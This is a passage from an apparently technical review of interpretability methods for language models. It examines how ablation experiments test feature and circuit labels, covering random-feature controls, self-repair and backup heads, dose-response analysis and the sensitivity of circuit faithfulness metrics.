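The largest gain was "irms", at 19.4 points, which made it about as likely as "DI". Next were "ulf", "int", "ares", "acing", "aced", "annie" and "ailing", which gained 1.4 to 2.9 points each. Each of these tokens follows an F, so although they look like meaningless fragments on their own, they form "Firms", "Fares", "Facing", "Faced", "Fannie", "Failing" and the beginnings of words such as "Fulfil" and "Fintech".

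If the path leads the model to treat the F as part of an acronym, removing the path should make the model fall back on ordinary words beginning with F. The gains are therefore roughly what the label implies. The result would be stronger if Udell had recorded this prediction before running the test, because a connection is easy to find once the tokens are known.

Rescaling cannot explain these gains, because it multiplies every remaining probability by the same factor and so preserves their order. Before the ablation, the seven tokens ranked below "DI" were other endings for an acronym, such as "D", "DR" and "ID". Their probabilities rounded to 0.0%, but they ranked above "irms". Rescaling would have given them the largest gains, but none of them is among the eight tokens that gained most. In the control, the gains did go to acronym endings, led by "DF", "OD" and "ID".

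So ordinary F-words rose relative to acronym endings. We cannot tell from the probabilities whether the path had been suppressing the F-words or promoting acronym endings as a group, because lowering the logits of all acronym endings by 5 has the same effect on the probabilities as raising all other logits by 5. We would need to look at the logits to tell which had changed.

### Two paths with the same label

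Udell gave the label "C-words" to two paths, a shorter one in layers 3 to 9 and a longer one in layers 1 to 10. The prompt for both was "According to a new report from C", which the model tends to complete as CNET, Citi or Crain.

| Token | Before | Shorter path | Its control | Longer path | Its control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "NET" | 14.9% | −14.9 | −14.8 | −14.9 | −14.9 |
| "iti" | 10.4% | −10.4 | −1.9 | −4.9 | −6.2 |
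| "rain" | 6.1% | −6.1 | −4.9 | +5.2 | −5.7 |
| "-" | 3.6% | +3.0 | −2.9 | +3.4 | −3.0 |
| "Net" | 2.8% | −2.8 | −2.7 | −2.7 | −2.7 |
| "IO" | 2.4% | −2.4 | −1.6 | −2.4 | −2.1 |
| "Q" | 2.0% | −2.0 | +7.9 | −1.5 | +5.1 |
| Largest gain | | "." +29.2 | "Q" +7.9 | "ri" +7.2 | "AG" +11.9 |

The controls remove "NET" just as fully, so its loss is not evidence about C-words in particular. Without the control columns, that loss would look like strong support for both labels. The model's top answer here seems so fragile that zeroing one arbitrary feature per layer removes it.

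The shorter path still passes a better test, which compares the tokens that replaced "NET". In its control, the tokens that gained probability were "Q", "red", "AG", "ough" and "FO". These make CQ, Cred, CAG, Cough and CFO, so the control shifted probability between words starting with "C". Ablating the labelled path instead raised ".", ",", "that" and "ratings", as though "C" were already a complete word. The full stop gained 29.2 percentage points, although it started at no more than 2% and rescaling alone would have raised it to about 3.5% at most. Rescaling explains most of the hyphen's rise from 3.6% to 6.6%, since it would give about 6.3% by itself.

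Removing the longer path raised "ri", "rain", "uy", "iner", "att", "og" and "rav", all of which continue a word that begins with C. These tokens should have fallen if the path promoted C-words in general. Rescaling alone would have raised "rain" to roughly 9%, which accounts for more than half of its rise to 11.3%. But rescaling does not account for the rise in "ri", which began at 2% or less and gained 7.2 points.

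Most of the tokens that did fall are in capitals: "NET", "IO", "Q", "ME", "TV" and "NA". The path may therefore help the model continue C as an uppercase abbreviation rather than an ordinary word. "iti" doesn't fit this account, but it fell more in the control. The revised label is a guess from one prompt and would need other prompts to confirm it.

### Tests outside the chosen prompts

Udell tried two harder tests. In the first, zeroing every feature except those in a path wrecked the output. Udell concluded that the strongest version of the claim, that these graphs are circuits that work by themselves, must be false. The result is unsurprising for paths of five to ten features, because Marks and colleagues needed around 100 nodes to recover most of the behaviour in a smaller model. It is evidence against the paths producing the answer alone, but little evidence for or against the labels.

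The other test bears directly on the labels. Udell ablated paths on hundreds of short snippets of web text, where the labels mostly don't apply, and the averaged effects looked like noise. Udell had hoped for no effect and was right to be disappointed, because zeroing a feature that is already inactive changes nothing. Some of the features must therefore have been active, either because the snippets contained a few C-words and parentheses or because the features respond to more than their labels suggest. We can't determine which from averages over a few hundred texts.

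The later replication on five prompts did not find full explanations. In a footnote to it, David Udell reports that the ablation results "do clean up at scale" on a larger sample of text, but he gives no figures. His report makes the noise less worrying, but it doesn't establish how specific any of the four paths is.

### Random features can remove an answer

The problem with "NET" is common. In the June 2026 version of their paper, Birardi and Paulo report 44,596 interventions on Gemma-2 2B that were meant to change one answer into another. The earlier comparison for US states came from this set.

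A program assigns their labels by measuring each feature in a graph on a few extra prompts about the same concepts, then applying fixed rules to the pattern of activity. For example, it puts a feature that peaks on "is" and "the" just before the word "capital" into a supernode called "Say (capital)". To change the answer from Texas's capital to Minnesota's, they multiply the features labelled for Texas by −2 and those labelled for Minnesota by 20, without freezing attention.

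They compared the labelled sets with two controls. The random control had as many features in each layer as the labelled set, chosen from outside all the relevant supernodes. The high-influence control added features from each graph in descending order of influence on the output until their total influence matched that of the labelled set. The table shows how often each kind of intervention produced the intended answer.

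| Question | Pairs | Labelled | Random | High-influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a city's state | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Author of a character's book | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of a product's company | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

These figures somewhat overstate how well the labelled sets did, because the researchers tried seven combinations of labelled supernodes at several strengths for each pair and counted the best result. For the random sets, they searched the same strengths but used only three draws. In the painting domain, the high-influence control covered only 56 pairs, and its difference from the labelled sets could be due to chance.

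The labelled sets do much worse with one fixed combination and strength, though still better than random sets. The same runs also show how often the original answer disappeared.

| Question | New answer, labelled | New answer, random | Old answer gone, labelled | Old answer gone, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 31.4% | 4.6% | 92.8% | 83.4% |
| Book authors | 6.7% | 0.0% | 64.4% | 88.1% |
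| Company founders | 23.5% | 0.5% | 64.4% | 87.4% |
| Painters | 4.4% | 0.0% | 37.8% | 74.4% |

For state capitals, random sets succeed 4.6% of the time at the fixed setting but 0.7% when the best of several attempts counts. Extra attempts cannot lower a success rate, so the two figures cannot have come from the same scoring of the same runs. Both are far below the rates for labelled sets, so the comparison between labelled and random sets still holds.

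The last two columns are more relevant to ablation. In three of the four domains, random features removed the original answer more often than the labelled features did. If Birardi and Paulo had measured only how often the original answer disappeared, as many ablation studies do, they would have ranked random features above the labelled ones.

Their explanation is that removing an answer only requires enough features to cover the circuit behind it, while supplying a new one requires features that represent that specific answer. The claim about supplying an answer is convincing, but the claim about removing one fits the random sets poorly, because those features came from outside the supernodes and so should not have covered the circuit. General disruption seems a more likely cause, since each random intervention also amplified many features twentyfold, which could easily move the model away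 from its original answer.

Some failed interventions help show what the features do, because the model produces an unexpected but related token. When the researchers suppressed Windows and amplified the "company" features for Oculus, the model stopped producing the name of Microsoft's founder, but it produced "Rift", an Oculus product, instead of "Palmer", the name of Oculus's founder. When they tried to change Vermont to Kansas, it produced Hutchinson, a city in Kansas, instead of Topeka, the state capital. The researchers suggest that the "company" features encode products and that the "Kansas" features encode Kansas cities in general.

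Other unexpected tokens are not evidence of what a feature means. Swapping Ohio for Oklahoma at the default strength made the model output "AddTagHelper", a fragment of programming code, while a quarter of that strength gave the intended result. Correctly labeled features can also interfere with one another. Amplifying the features for the target book and author redirected 66.7% of the book questions, but amplifying the character features as well cut this to 5.6%. The character features seem to represent what the model has read, so they help little in changing its output.

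The best evidence that the labels themselves matter comes from the Dallas graph, which a person had already labelled by hand. The researchers tried to redirect the answers for the other 49 states to Austin. They succeeded for 38 states using the hand-labelled features and for 40 using the program's features. When they shuffled the labels among the hand-picked features, they succeeded for none.

An earlier version of that test had a flawed control. Its high-influence features inherited the program's labels, and the experiment then used those labels to select subsets of the features. Sets of 21, 100 and 200 features appeared to succeed for 63%, 69% and 82% of states. Without the labels, the rates were 6%, 12% and 2%.

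### Heads that promote and suppress

Many labels name only the tokens that a component promotes, but copy suppression in GPT-2 small shows that a head's main function can be to lower a token's logit. Other components promote or suppress tokens depending on the text, so a rise in a token's logit after ablating them may be what a good label implies.

A clear example is the eight-layer Sudoku-solving transformer that Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*. Its vocabulary has one token for each way of placing a digit in a cell. Many heads in the middle layers attend to a particular row, column or box, or to three neighbouring ones. For instance, a head that covers a column lowers the logit of 7 in every cell of that column if the column already contains a 7, and raises it otherwise.

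Both effects follow from the rule that a digit may appear only once in a column. But someone who listed the tokens with the largest increases on a single board might label the head "promotes 7s". On a board where the column already had a 7, ablating the head would then raise the tokens it supposedly promotes.

Kniazev and Fijalkow predicted before the ablation that illegal placements would become more likely, and only in the head's own region. They then replaced the output of each of three heads with its average. The logits of illegal placements rose by 1.43, 1.69 and 0.94 in the heads' own regions and fell by 0.11 to 0.22 in comparison regions of the same kind. This confirms that the heads suppress illegal placements. The evidence for promotion is weaker because it comes only from the heads' direct effects on the logits.

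The same model provides a clear example of a token gaining probability with little increase in its logit. In its last layer, 91 neurons each detect that a certain cell has only one possible digit left. The researchers took 1,000 boards where the model split its probability about evenly between two such cells, and ablated the neurons for the cell it was about to fill. The correct digit's logit there fell by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59. Most of that probability went to the other cell, whose logit rose by only 0.66. From the probabilities alone, it would seem that the neurons had been strongly suppressing the other cell.

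The label "promotes the correct digit" is also too specific for these neurons. When one is active, it raises the scores of all nine digits for its cell by nearly the same amount. The correct digit scores highest because earlier layers have already put it ahead. The neuron in effect signals that the cell is ready to fill, so ablating it should lower the scores of the wrong digits as well as the correct one.

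Language models combine promotion and suppression in a similar way when they write lists. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct to name three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. At each step, the MLP layers raised the logits of all three answers, even those the model had already given. In later layers, attention and the MLPs then lowered the logits of the answers already on the list.

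Researchers blocked attention from the last token to the earlier answers and measured how the MLP outputs changed. Suppose a model listing cities has so far answered "Beijing". With attention intact, the MLPs used that word to lower "Beijing" in late layers and also to raise new answers such as "Shanghai". Blocking attention therefore removes both the suppression of "Beijing" and some of the support for "Shanghai". If a researcher had labelled this route "avoids repetition", the lost support for "Shanghai" would look like an unrelated side effect, although raising new answers is part of the same task.

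Yan and Jia kept only lists with three correct answers, used one wording per model and dataset, and mostly read direct effects from each component's output. Their results show that one source of information can both raise and lower tokens, but not how much each effect matters to the final answer.

A part can raise ")" and lower "(" in one operation, so the charitable reading of Udell's parentheses path is possible, but that doesn't show it is correct. Critics could fairly object that "it must also suppress something" can be used to explain away any awkward result. A researcher can answer this objection only by naming the suppressed tokens before the ablation, as Kniazev and Fijalkow did.

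### Putting a number on specificity

A list of eight gains and eight losses is hard to compare across features, so some researchers reduce it to one score. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, uses a ratio:

Specificity = (drop in the target) / (average absolute change in everything else)

If ablating a feature lowers its target by 2.0 and moves the other outputs by 0.1 on average, the score is 2.0/0.1 = 20. A score near 1 means the ablation lowered the target by about as much as it moved the other outputs on average. A negative score means the target rose.

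Bal first applied this to dictionaries trained on a small artificial network, where the true features are known. The median score was 168.8 for a good dictionary, and 133.8 when Bal retrained and tested it with stricter controls on randomness. Scores in a deliberately poor dictionary went as low as −902.5. Bal then tested a published dictionary for GPT-2 small on 83 concepts, each defined by eight prompts that contained it and eight that did not. Only seven concepts had a reasonably close match among the features. The median score for those seven was 1.63 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 5.34).

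The ratio fell from over 100 to under 2 partly because it measures different things in the two networks. The artificial network has exact targets, whereas in GPT-2 small the target is a set of tokens that Bal associated with the concept, and "everything else" is the tokens for the other concepts. The sample of seven features is also very small. Still, ablating a typical one of the seven moved its own concept's tokens only slightly more than those of unrelated concepts.

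The score can depend heavily on which tokens count as "everything else". Suppose someone calculated it from probabilities for Udell's parentheses path, comparing the target, ")", with all other tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000. The target drops by 42.2 points. The other tokens can move by at most 157.8 points in total, or about 0.003 each on average, so the ratio of the target's change to the average change would exceed 13,000. That would look like near-perfect specificity, even though "(" rose by 32.6 points, because averaging over thousands of tokens that barely move hides one large side effect. Researchers should compare the target with a smaller set of plausible alternatives and report the largest change as well as the average.

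A score of zero can mislead as well. Bal matched features to concepts by the absolute value of their cosine similarity, which treats a vector and its opposite as equally good matches. The first version of the code then raised every matched feature to see whether its target rose. When a feature pointed the opposite way, raising it pushed the target below zero, the network's output function clipped it to zero, and the measured effect was exactly 0.0. Bal noticed the error because a test case had a known answer, but on a language model, where nobody knows the answer, it would have made the label look wrong.

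An ablation score of zero may also mean that the feature was never active. In the first test of the poor dictionary, 17 of 22 matched features scored exactly zero, and none of the 17 was active when its supposed concept was present, so ablating them could not have changed anything. Their labels do fail, but for a different reason than the labels of features that are active and have no effect. One run before ablation is enough to check whether a feature is active and so tell the two cases apart.

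### What a label must predict in advance

A label becomes testable when researchers turn it into a list of expected changes before they see any. The longer C-words path is a good candidate, because its first label failed and the revised one, that it favours abbreviations in capitals over ordinary words, has not yet faced a test. A fair test would use new prompts and fix the following beforehand:

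- **The tokens that should fall.** This should be a whole class, such as all endings in capitals that make a known abbreviation. The model's top token is not enough, since the controls removed "NET" too.
- **The tokens that should rise.** Here these are lower-case endings such as "rain". Their logits should rise relative to a neutral group, such as punctuation, so that rescaling cannot produce the result.
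- **The tokens and texts that should not change.** Punctuation should keep roughly its old logits on the test prompts. On prompts that end in another letter, the ablation should do little, unless the label is really about abbreviations in general.
- **The size of the effect compared with chance.** One arbitrary feature per layer is too weak a control. Researchers need many random sets from the same layers, with features about as active on the prompt as the labelled ones.
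- **The effect of the opposite change.** Amplifying the path should favour abbreviations. This is harder to achieve by accident than a loss, as the swaps in Gemma-2 2B showed, provided that the researchers choose the direction and strength before they look at the output.

If a token that isn't on the list rises by more than it does in nearly all the random sets, the label is incomplete. The researchers can then add the token to the next version of the label and test that version on new prompts.

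## Whether other components hide a node's effect

Suppose a researcher labels a head "copies names to the output", ablates it, and finds that the model still gives the right name. The label may be wrong, or the head may do what the label says and later parts of the network may have made up for its loss. Researchers have found such compensation in many models, but they disagree about whether the later parts start contributing only when another component fails or contribute all the time.

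### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues ran into this problem with the backup heads of the Mary-and-John circuit. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much these heads hide. Ablating the three name movers changed the gap between the two names' logits by only 0.28 out of 2.57. Ablating the name movers together with eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. Someone who saw only the first result might conclude that the name movers hardly matter.

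Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups were caused by dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation when they found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout. They gave the model 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. They ablated one layer at a time, using activations from 15 other prompts, and measured the change in each later layer's direct effect on the model's top token.

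In the examples in "The Hydra Effect", ablating one attention layer made a later attention layer contribute more, which is the effect the paper is named for. Several late MLP layers that had been lowering the top token's logit also lowered it less after the ablation. For ablated layers in the middle of the network, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logits. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit on the ablated layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the later changes.

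McGrath and colleagues describe two simple ways in which an ablation could change nothing. Suppose a layer adds 2 to a logit:

- **Erasure.** A later part subtracts whatever the layer adds. The total is 0 before the ablation and 0 after it.
- **Self-repair.** A later part adds nothing while the layer works, and adds 2 when the layer fails. The total is 2 before and 2 after.

The layer's total effect is zero under both erasure and self-repair. In erasure, the later part was already active before the ablation, which only removes its input, whereas in self-repair the ablation causes the later part to become active.

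Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, found a similar gap between direct and total effects in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on multiple-choice questions. A set of 32 heads and 13 MLP layers supplied 80% of the positive direct effect on the correct letter. To measure each node's total effect, they replaced its activation with the one from a question with a different answer. The total effects followed the direct ones "only somewhat", and the two nodes with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects.

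They had no satisfying explanation. Later components might weaken overconfident logits, or mixing two prompts or holding the final rescaling fixed might have distorted the measurements. One head showed the opposite pattern. Its total effect was large because it passes information about which answer is correct to the heads that pick the letter. Measuring only direct effects would have missed most of what it does.

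### Partial and uneven repair on ordinary text

These studies used narrow sets of prompts, and McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers. Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads in several families of models, using up to a million tokens of ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect. Self-repair occurred when they ablated many of the late heads, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the loss, so the model did better without the head. For some heads, the direct effect had no clear relation to the ablation's effect. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single mechanism.

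One source they found is the rescaling before the logits. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream shorter, and the model then scales up everything that remains. If r is the old scaling factor divided by the new one, then

change in logit = (r − 1) × original logit + r × (change in the head's direct effect)

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the head supplied 0.5 of it, and r is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31, so rescaling alone offsets 0.19 of the 0.5. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

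The other source is a small number of neurons that partly erase what a head writes. If a head adds x to a logit, a later neuron that reads the head's output may subtract 0.7x. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. In Llama-7B, the most important such neuron in the last MLP layer compensated for 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases studied. In another model, the neurons responsible differed between prompts. Attention head L10H7 in GPT-2 small, whose function is copy suppression, produces the same result.

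Neither source requires the network to detect damage. Rushing and Nanda also observed the backup name movers copying names on general text, so "backup" describes what these heads do on one task. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many components correct whatever error remains in the residual stream's current prediction. If an early head had already copied the name, later heads would have no error to correct. They also acknowledge evidence against this idea, such as the fact that induction heads don't seem to have backups.

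They consider self-repair a limited threat to finding circuits, because a few nodes have such large effects that they still stand out after other components partly compensate. Labels for what a node does are more vulnerable, because testing a label depends on how much the model's prediction for a particular token changes and in which direction.

### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the components that seem to compensate for an ablated part were already responding to it in the intact model, and that ablating it only changes the signal they respond to.

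The study's main task is to judge whether a statement is true or false. Each true statement has a false partner that differs only in the fact it asserts. The study measures a model's verdict by the gap between the average logits of the right and wrong answer words. In each of four models, one or two neurons, called the core, account for just over half of this gap.

Instead of switching the core off, the researchers set its signal to a chosen strength, the dose λ. If the core neuron's activation is a on one statement and a′ on its partner, the dose sets it to

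(a + a′)/2 + λ(a − a′)/2

At λ = +1 the neuron has its normal value. At λ = 0 it is halfway between its values for the two statements, so it no longer distinguishes them. At λ = −1 it has its value for the other statement and indicates the opposite verdict.

Every ordinary ablation also gives the core some dose, but the researcher doesn't choose it. Suppose the neuron is 5 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, so the neutral value is 3. Setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −1.5 on the true statement, which more than reverses the signal. On the false statement it gives a dose of +1.5, which strengthens the signal the ablation was meant to remove. Mean ablation is neutral on average if the reference texts are balanced, but the dose on a single pair reached 5.1 in size. Resampling from the same task gives a dose near +1 if the replacement comes from a statement of the same kind,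 and near −1 if it doesn't.

The researchers then measure what a later component contributes while they hold the core at a given dose. They replace the component's activation with its value on the partner statement and record how much the verdict weakens. This contribution, E, is positive if the component supports the right answer and negative if it opposes it. They propose that it follows a straight line:

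E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the component contributes when the core is neutral, and γ is how strongly the component responds to the core. If γ is negative, the component contributes less the more strongly the core signals the right answer, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a counterweight. If γ is positive, the component passes the core's signal on, and they call it a relay.

### A neuron that changes sides

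A neuron in layer 38 of Gemma-2-9B acts as a counterweight but can look like a backup. Its output weights promote the word "wrong", but in the intact model it works against the right answer on both true and false statements. The fitted line has γ = −0.727, and "own" is −0.332 on true statements and −0.103 on false ones.

| Dose on the core | True: line | True: measured | False: line | False: measured |
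|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 (normal) | −1.06 | −1.42 | −0.83 | −0.72 |
| −1 (opposite) | +0.40 | +0.47 | +0.62 | +0.61 |

On false statements, the line gives −0.103 − 0.727 = −0.83 at the normal dose and −0.103 + 0.727 = +0.62 at the opposite dose. The neuron goes from opposing the right answer to supporting it, though its response to the core hasn't changed. It pushes against whichever answer the core signals, and the swap makes the core signal the wrong answer instead of the right one.

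At the neutral dose, the line gives a value of −0.10 for the neuron on false statements. A researcher who compared only the intact model with the model at this dose would find that the neuron's opposition had nearly vanished, and might report that the neuron had compensated. But the line is approximate, and on true statements it understates the neuron's normal opposition by about a quarter.

The neuron that subtracts 0.7x in Rushing and Nanda's example fits the same equation, with "own" at zero.

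### How well the line fits

Ahmad and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, using 478 to 598 pairs of statements per model. They chose the components to test from the weights alone, picking those that promote or suppress words about truth and falsity. They report that 68 of the 81 components the core could influence follow the law, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed statistical significance.

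The count of 68 is weaker evidence for a straight line than it seems, because a component needed a slope reliably different from zero to be included, but the line did not have to fit well. The researchers tested the shape separately by fitting each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then taking new measurements at +½ and −½. The lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variance at the new doses, depending on the model, with a typical error of 9% of the component's range.

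A component that switches on could pass that test too. If it contributed nothing until the dose fell to 0, then rose steadily to 1 at a dose of −1, a line fitted at the same three doses would miss the two new measurements by only 8% of the range and explain 89% of their variance. The original three doses better distinguish this component from one already responding at the normal dose, because the line would explain only 75% of its variance there. The median in the four models was between 82% and 91%, which favours a response already under way at the normal dose. But some components fit badly, and for one of Mistral's strongest counterweights, the line predicted the measurements at the new doses no better than their average would.

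Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their new doses lie between the old ones, so success at the new doses shows that the response is smooth but not that it is linear. A slightly curved line fitted much better than a straight one. The response levels off beyond a dose of −1, and they do not apply the law there.

Two other findings support the claim that the connection exists before any ablation. First, the more closely a component's input weights align with the core's output, the larger its slope tends to be, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. But the weights don't predict the slope's sign, and they predict the component's ordinary effect about as well as they predict the slope's size. Second, the same responses appeared in versions of the models not yet trained to follow instructions. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the change in the three components checked. This is compatible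 with Rushing and Nanda's 30%, because a swap replaces the core's signal and need not shorten the residual stream.

The study covers one task, measured at one token, and all the components had readable labels. The researchers say their results don't rule out a component that is unaffected by the core in the intact model and becomes active only after an ablation.

### The Mary-and-John heads again

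Ahmad and colleagues also applied the dose to GPT-2 small, using a task and heads that others had already identified. The core consisted of two of the three name movers, and the partner sentence swapped the two names. Ten of the circuit's heads are in later layers, where the core can influence them. Seven of these followed the law, all with negative slopes. The line explained a median of 97% of the variance in these seven, a better fit than for most components in the larger models.

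The seven heads that responded measurably to the core include five of the seven that the researchers list as backups. The other two backups showed no measurable response. L10H7, the copy suppression head, has by far the steepest slope, at −0.886. That is nearly three times the sum of the five backups' slopes, so much of the apparent repair in this circuit may come from L10H7 suppressing less.

The remaining exception was the other negative name mover, whose contribution fell and then rose as the dose changed. This head receives much of the core's signal through L10H7, so the researchers suspected that L10H7 was interfering. When they controlled L10H7 along with the core, the head's response became nearly linear and its slope almost quadrupled. This is a good test of their explanation, but it also shows that one component's response can depend on whether other components are also controlled.

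A head can have a negative slope and still favour the right answer. The third name mover is among the seven, and Wang and colleagues had found that it favours "Mary". Its slope is negative because it contributes more when the other two contribute less. The same may be true of the backups, so "standing opposition" describes their response to the name movers better than their effect on the answer.

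### Telling a backup from a counterweight

Gong and colleagues instead regard the same heads as dormant parts that ablation activates. They prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in any measurement of single components in the intact model. Their method therefore ablates each head twice, once with the name movers present and once with them removed, and ranks the heads by how much the effect grows. It separated the known backups from other heads with a score of 0.941, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. When they replaced the name movers with other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, their method scored about 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular. When they removed the name movers but froze the heads they had found at their normal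 outputs, the model's preference for the right name dropped sharply.

These results show that the backups matter after an ablation, but not that they were dormant before it. Suppose the name movers add 2.0 to the logit difference and a later head adds 1.5 − 1.2λ, where λ is 1 in the intact model and 0 when the name movers are gone. The head adds only 0.3 normally, so it looks almost dormant. The other results follow as well:

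| What the researcher does | Logit difference | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.3 | |
| Ablate the name movers | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Ablate the later head | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| Ablate both | 0 | 2.3 |
| Ablate the name movers, freeze the later head | 0.3 | 2.0 |

Ablating both components together does about twice as much damage as the two separate ablations combined, and freezing the later head removes most of the remaining effect. But this head responds linearly, with a fixed slope, and never switches on.

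The two accounts differ when the name movers are only partly weakened. If the head has a standing connection to the name movers, weakening them by a tenth should raise its contribution by about a tenth of the full increase. A true backup's contribution should stay at its normal level until the name movers have lost much of their signal, then rise. Ahmad and colleagues measured only one level between normal and neutral, which is too few to locate such a threshold. They also averaged over hundreds of prompts, so if each prompt had its own threshold, many abrupt switches could average out to a smooth slope.

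A decisive experiment would therefore weaken the name movers in many small steps and measure each backup's response on individual prompts. It would fit both a straight line and a threshold to the responses at half of the doses, then test which better predicts the responses at the other half. It could include the two backups that did not respond in the dose experiment, since they are the best candidates for threshold behavior.

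Without a further test, a single ablation is a poor basis for calling a head a "backup", because components that are not backups can also contribute more after another is removed. It is an equally poor basis for rejecting the ablated node's label. If the node has a large direct effect on the tokens its label names but a small total effect, a researcher can check whether later components' contributions changed. If both effects are small, compensation at the output is a less likely explanation, though the node may still act through later components. Compensation also explains only some of the mismatches between labels and ablations. It can explain why expected tokens fall less than they should, but it does not obviously explain why unrelated tokens rise.

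## Whether the choice of ablation decides the result

Later parts of a network respond to an ablation even when none of them is a backup, because they have to compute on whatever value the researcher puts in. They may never receive such a value in normal use. Suppose a circuit contains a node that outputs max(0, x + s − 10), where x carries the information the task needs. The other input, s, comes from a node outside the circuit and stays between 9 and 11 on every text. If x is 2, the output depends on how the researcher replaces s:

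| Replacement | Value of s | Node's output |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 10 | 2 |
| Value from another prompt | 9 to 11 | 1 to 3 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 |

The circuit is the same in every row. Mean ablation leaves its signal intact, resampling adds some noise to it, and zeroing blocks it completely, even though s carries no information about the task.

Common interventions do push networks into unusual states. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examined three of them, including sparse autoencoders and distributed alignment search. The altered activations differed from natural ones more than natural ones differ from each other, even when the model behaved as intended.

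### Six choices behind one score

Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders examined how much such details matter in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*. Anyone who tests a circuit has to decide:

1. how finely to divide the network (into layers, heads, neurons or features)
2. whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths from input to output
3. what value to put in
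4. whether to do so at every token position or only at some
5. whether to damage a normal run or repair a corrupted one
6. whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

They compared seven earlier studies and found no two that had made the same six choices.

The second choice, whether to ablate nodes or edges, greatly changes the score of the Mary-and-John circuit. The circuit was described as a set of edges but tested by nodes. The test replaced the outputs of heads outside the circuit, so every connection between two heads inside it kept working, including any missing from the diagram. This test gave the score of 87%. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated every edge missing from the diagram, the median score rose well above 100%, which means the isolated circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does. The edge test more closely matches the circuit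 as drawn, and on that test the circuit imitates the model less well.

Smaller changes also moved the score:

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Use values from another prompt instead of averages | Lower |
| Ablate at all token positions, ignoring those the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Calculate the averages from more sentences | Higher |
| Use only sentences that name the repeated person first | Higher |
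| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Higher |

The last row reflects only how the scores are averaged. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. The circuit's average of 2 is 80% of the model's average of 2.5. But if we calculate the percentage for each prompt first, we get 50% and 200%, which average 125%. On real prompts the percentages varied far more, and a few were in the tens of thousands. A circuit that is close to the model on average may therefore match it on few individual prompts.

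The docstring circuit, which predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation, had seemed to match its model almost exactly. It gave the right name on 58% of prompts, compared with 56% for the full model. That test ablated nodes by replacing their values with values from other prompts. Replacing the values on edges in the same way made the circuit look much worse, while replacing them with averages made it look better. Restricting the circuit to the token positions in its description also lowered the score sharply, so it seems to rely on computation at positions the description leaves out.

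In a third case, the replacement values supplied a wrong answer. A circuit in Pythia-2.8B recalls whether an athlete plays football, basketball or baseball. If researchers replace everything in the model with averages, the model picks the right sport about a third of the time, as guessing would. If they use values from a prompt about an athlete in another sport, the model is never right, because those values point to the other sport. The circuit's score also fell to zero under this resampling. The original researchers wanted only to locate where the model recalls the fact, so the result doesn't refute them.

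### The ablation partly sets the task

Miller and colleagues argue that often none of these tests is the correct one, and they support this with a tiny transformer whose weights a compiler generated from a known program. At each position, the model outputs the fraction of characters so far that are "x". One edge carries the input to an attention head in the second layer, and the head uses only each token's position from that input.

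Positions are the same in every input of a given length. Resampling the edge that carries this information therefore leaves it intact, so the circuit does not need the edge unless the ablation is done by zeroing, which destroys the information. Earlier researchers defined the true circuit by zeroing but searched for it by resampling, and concluded that three search methods performed imperfectly. When Miller and colleagues used resampling for both steps and had all three methods score edges, each method recovered the circuit perfectly.

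The same question arises for the Mary-and-John circuit. If the circuit should include whatever makes the model predict a name, the test has to remove the information that a name comes next, as zeroing does. If the circuit only needs to choose between two names once a name is due, averages over similar sentences are better. Averages over ordinary web text are unsuitable for this second purpose because they would remove much of the information that a name comes next.

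This defence explains why two tests can disagree about an edge that carries constant information, but it doesn't justify every difference in the table above. For example, researchers who average over more sentences aren't trying to answer a different question.

### The constant that does the least harm

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose a principled way to choose the replacement value. They observe that an ablation can hurt a model's performance both by deleting information that later nodes use and by inserting misleading information, which they call spoofing. Only the harm from deletion indicates how important the node is to the model.

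Their method replaces the node's activation with a constant a\*, chosen to keep the ablated model as close as possible to the original:

a\* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M_a(x), M(x))

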